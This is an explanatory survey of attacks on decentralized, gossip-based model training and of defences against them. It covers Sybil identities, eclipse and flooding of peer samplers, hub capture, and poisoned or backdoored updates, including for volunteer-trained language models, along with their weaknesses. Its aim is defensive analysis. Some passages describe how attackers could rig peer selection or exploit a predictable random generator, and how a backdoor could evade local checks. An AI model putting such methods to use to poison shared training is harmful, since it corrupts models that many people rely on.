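In a Sybil attack, one party takes part under many identities. Ten attackers among 100 nodes might be ten separate computers or ten programs on one laptop, and the honest nodes can't tell which. Copying a program takes almost no effort, so the attacker can easily add more identities. If it adds 90, the network has 190 nodes and 100 of them are Byzantine. An honest node that draws five neighbours then gets three or more attackers in over half of all rounds, up from 0.7% before the identities were added.

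An attacker who can open new links under new names can exceed any bound on Byzantine neighbours, because such bounds count identities. Choosing a safe number of draws in RPEL requires knowing the largest possible share of attackers, and practical clipping requires a limit b on Byzantine weight. Drawing more neighbours doesn't help once attackers hold a majority of the identities, because a larger sample is more likely to reflect that majority.

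RankGuard is less exposed than these methods in one respect, because it evaluates each model on private data and requires no estimate of the share of attackers. But an attacker with more identities still gets more attempts, and a smaller share of the models that arrive are honest. Gregoriadis and colleagues leave defence against Sybil attacks to the network layer and did not test more than 50% malicious nodes.

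The usual remedy is to tie influence to a scarce resource. A network can require a computational puzzle, a payment or proof of particular hardware for each identity or message, or it can keep a list of approved members. With puzzles or payments, attackers who have more computing power or money can still gain more influence. A membership list is stricter, but it again requires somebody to decide who may join.

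### Rigging the draw

In a network of thousands, no node knows every other, so each selects peers at random from a short list of identifiers, called a view. It refreshes this view by swapping entries with the nodes on it, a process called peer sampling. Honest nodes pass on whatever is in their views, while Byzantine nodes pass on only each other's identifiers. As these identifiers fill the views, honest nodes contact attackers more often and receive still more of their identifiers, even if the number of attackers stays fixed. In an eclipse attack, every identifier in a victim's view belongs to the attacker, and the victim no longer hears from any honest node.

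Brahms, a well-known protocol designed to resist this, fills part of each node's view with a sample of all the identifiers that node has ever received. The node hashes each identifier and keeps the one with the smallest hash. Sending an identifier repeatedly doesn't improve its chance of being kept, because its hash never changes. But the rest of the view still comes from recent messages. *AUPE* (Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Réveillère, 2026) reports that under Brahms, attackers who make up 24% of the nodes end up with 71% of the entries in honest nodes' views, and attackers who make up 28% end up with 80%.

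A node that draws five neighbours uniformly at random from a network that is 24% Byzantine gets a Byzantine majority in about 9% of training rounds. If it draws them from a view that is 71% Byzantine, it gets one in about 85% of rounds.

AUPE corrects the bias by having each node count how often it has received each identifier and admit frequent ones less readily. If the rarest identifier has arrived 5 times and another has arrived 50 times, the second has a 5/50, or 10%, chance of entering the node's sample memory. Some nodes run on secure hardware, recognize each other through a shared secret and pool their counts, which helps them judge more accurately which identifiers are over-represented. In simulations with 10,000 nodes, the attackers' share of honest nodes' views settled close to their share of the network, even when that was 26%.

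AUPE therefore restores the fair draw that RPEL and RankGuard assume, under conditions that an open network may not meet. Mukam and colleagues rule out Sybil attacks by assuming that sending messages takes significant resources. They also assume that no nodes join or leave while the protocol runs, and that attackers can't break into the secure hardware.

In *GRANITE*, Belal, Maouche and colleagues (2025) tested the two kinds of attack together on a network of 300 nodes, each with 20 neighbours. Byzantine nodes flooded the peer sampler with their identifiers and sent poisoned models to the nodes that then chose them. The researchers combined a robust clipping rule with BASALT, a peer sampler designed to resist flooding, and found that combining these two good defences did not make the system safe.

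BASALT limits the attackers' average share of a view, but the share still rises sharply in some rounds. With only 10% attackers using inner product manipulation, the digit classifier failed to converge even when nodes prepared for six times the expected number of attackers. A single spell of high attacker share damaged the model permanently. On a dataset of shopping records, the models repeatedly lost accuracy but recovered in between. A stricter setting, in which nodes discarded all but one of the models they received, worked with 10% attackers but not with 30%. With 30% using the A Little Is Enough attack, the F1 score on digits fell from 67% to 0.1% within 16 rounds. By round 40, 60% of the network was no longer reachable by all nodes, so honest nodes could not help each other recover.

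GRANITE gives each node a growing memory of every identifier it has encountered. Flooding by attackers works at first, but repeated identifiers add nothing to the memory, so the attackers' share of the views falls close to their true share within about 20 rounds. Nodes filter heavily at the start and less as the estimated share of attackers falls. With 30% attackers, GRANITE reached near-optimal results in most tests. On the shopping data under inner product manipulation, however, clipping failed and only a rule that discards distant models worked.

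Belal and colleagues note that, under existing theory, each node would need more than 180 neighbours to guarantee that clipping works against 30% attackers in the worst case. GRANITE used a ninth as many, but they have no convergence theorem for that smaller number. The memory also protects only against attackers with a limited supply of identities, because new identities created by a Sybil attacker would enter it as easily as honest newcomers do.

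### Networks that grow their own hubs

Some peer samplers create hubs on purpose, because a node linked to everyone can spread models quickly. In Elevator, each node asks its neighbours for their lists of peers and links to the identifiers that appear most often, until all nodes link to the same few hubs. One proposed training system uses these hubs to combine everyone's models, so the hubs act as servers.

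Legheraba, Rachdi and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, showed how easily attackers can become hubs. Byzantine nodes answered every request with a list of other Byzantine nodes, and when 2% of the network did this together, every hub was Byzantine. If hubs had been chosen at random, only about 2% of them would have been. Attackers who can make themselves hubs this way don't need to start at the centre of the network.

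Their remedy, LIFT, lets the hubs form and then replaces them. Every honest node feeds the identifiers of the current hubs into the same random number generator, so they all pick the same new hubs without a vote. In simulation, the protocol withstood up to 10% Byzantine nodes. It assumes that nodes can't choose their identifiers and that every node can look up any member of the network by number, which comes close to requiring a membership list. Attackers may also be able to get around the protocol, because it uses Java's standard generator, whose output anyone can predict. If they capture all the old hubs, they could try different combinations of their own identifiers in advance and install one that leads to favourable new hubs.

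Even if hubs are chosen fairly, a single Byzantine hub leaves training exposed because a hub's model reaches every node. Older simulations in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* (2024) are consistent with this. One simulated network had a Zipf pattern of links, in which a few nodes are far more popular than the rest. With attackers placed at random, honest nodes in that network resisted a backdoor less well than those in four other types of network.

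Movement gives attackers another opening. When vehicles or drones train together, links appear and vanish, and nodes rely on each other's reports of who is connected to whom. Attackers can invent links, deny real ones, repeat outdated reports or flood the network with doubtful claims. The method in *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) uses signed reports and witnesses, and scores each node separately on the reliability of its reports and the usefulness of its model, because a node can send excellent models while lying about the network. The method aims only for a sufficient picture of each node's surroundings, because mapping the whole network despite k Byzantine nodes would require the network to stay connected after the loss of any 2k nodes.

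### Training language models over the internet

Projects that train language models over the internet face the same choice between openness and control. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for decentralized training, controlled who could join an early run. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, people could contribute only by renting graphics processors that the company had selected, through its own platform, at around $20 an hour each. At that price, the 90 extra identities in the Sybil example would cost $1,800 an hour if each needed its own processor. This barrier would weaken if people could bring their own hardware, which the company planned to allow later. Requiring contributors to rent processors also leaves the content of their updates unchecked.

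Nous Research, which runs a training network called Psyche, has put much of its effort into reducing network traffic. Its *Democratizing AI* describes DeMo, a method that compresses momentum much as image compression handles a photograph, by breaking the numbers into components of different frequencies and keeping the strongest. This differs from averaging whole models. Compression may restrict the form a poisoned update can take, but an attacker can choose which components to make strong, so their strength is not evidence of honest training.

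CrowdGPT, a community project, is closer to a fully open network. The model card for its *Crowd-v1* describes a language model with about 657 million parameters and random starting weights, which volunteers can download and train together on their computers. Sharing the same starting weights means the volunteers don't have to merge unrelated models, but it doesn't establish who they are. The safety of such a project depends on how it combines their updates and whether it limits how many identities one person can use.

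There is little evidence on how attacks on gossip training affect models of this size. Researchers tested the state-override, sandtrap, dissensus and spectral heterogeneity attacks, and the defences against them, on small image classifiers. RankGuard's main model has at most 700 parameters, and its neural version has a single hidden layer of 64 units. The closest test on a language model is Gorbunov and colleagues' run with ALBERT-large, but that model is small by current standards and their protocol did not use gossip averaging.

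Some of the earlier results still suggest where gossip training of language models would be vulnerable. In GASLoC, each node swaps models with only one or two random partners at a time, too few for any rule that relies on a majority. Suppose 32 nodes train together, one of them Byzantine, and each honest node meets one random partner per exchange. Over 100 exchanges, an honest node has a 96% chance of meeting the attacker at least once. If it averages the two models with equal weight and no check, one meeting is enough for a state-override.

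Testing a partner's model on local text would add little computation in such a system. Calculating a model's error on a batch takes roughly a third of the work of a training step, because it skips the gradient. With 30 local steps between exchanges, testing two partners' models on one batch each would add about 2% to the computation. Nodes usually have similar data, so an honest node's model should rarely fail the test because it was trained on different text. A model with a backdoor could still pass if its trigger never appears in the test text.
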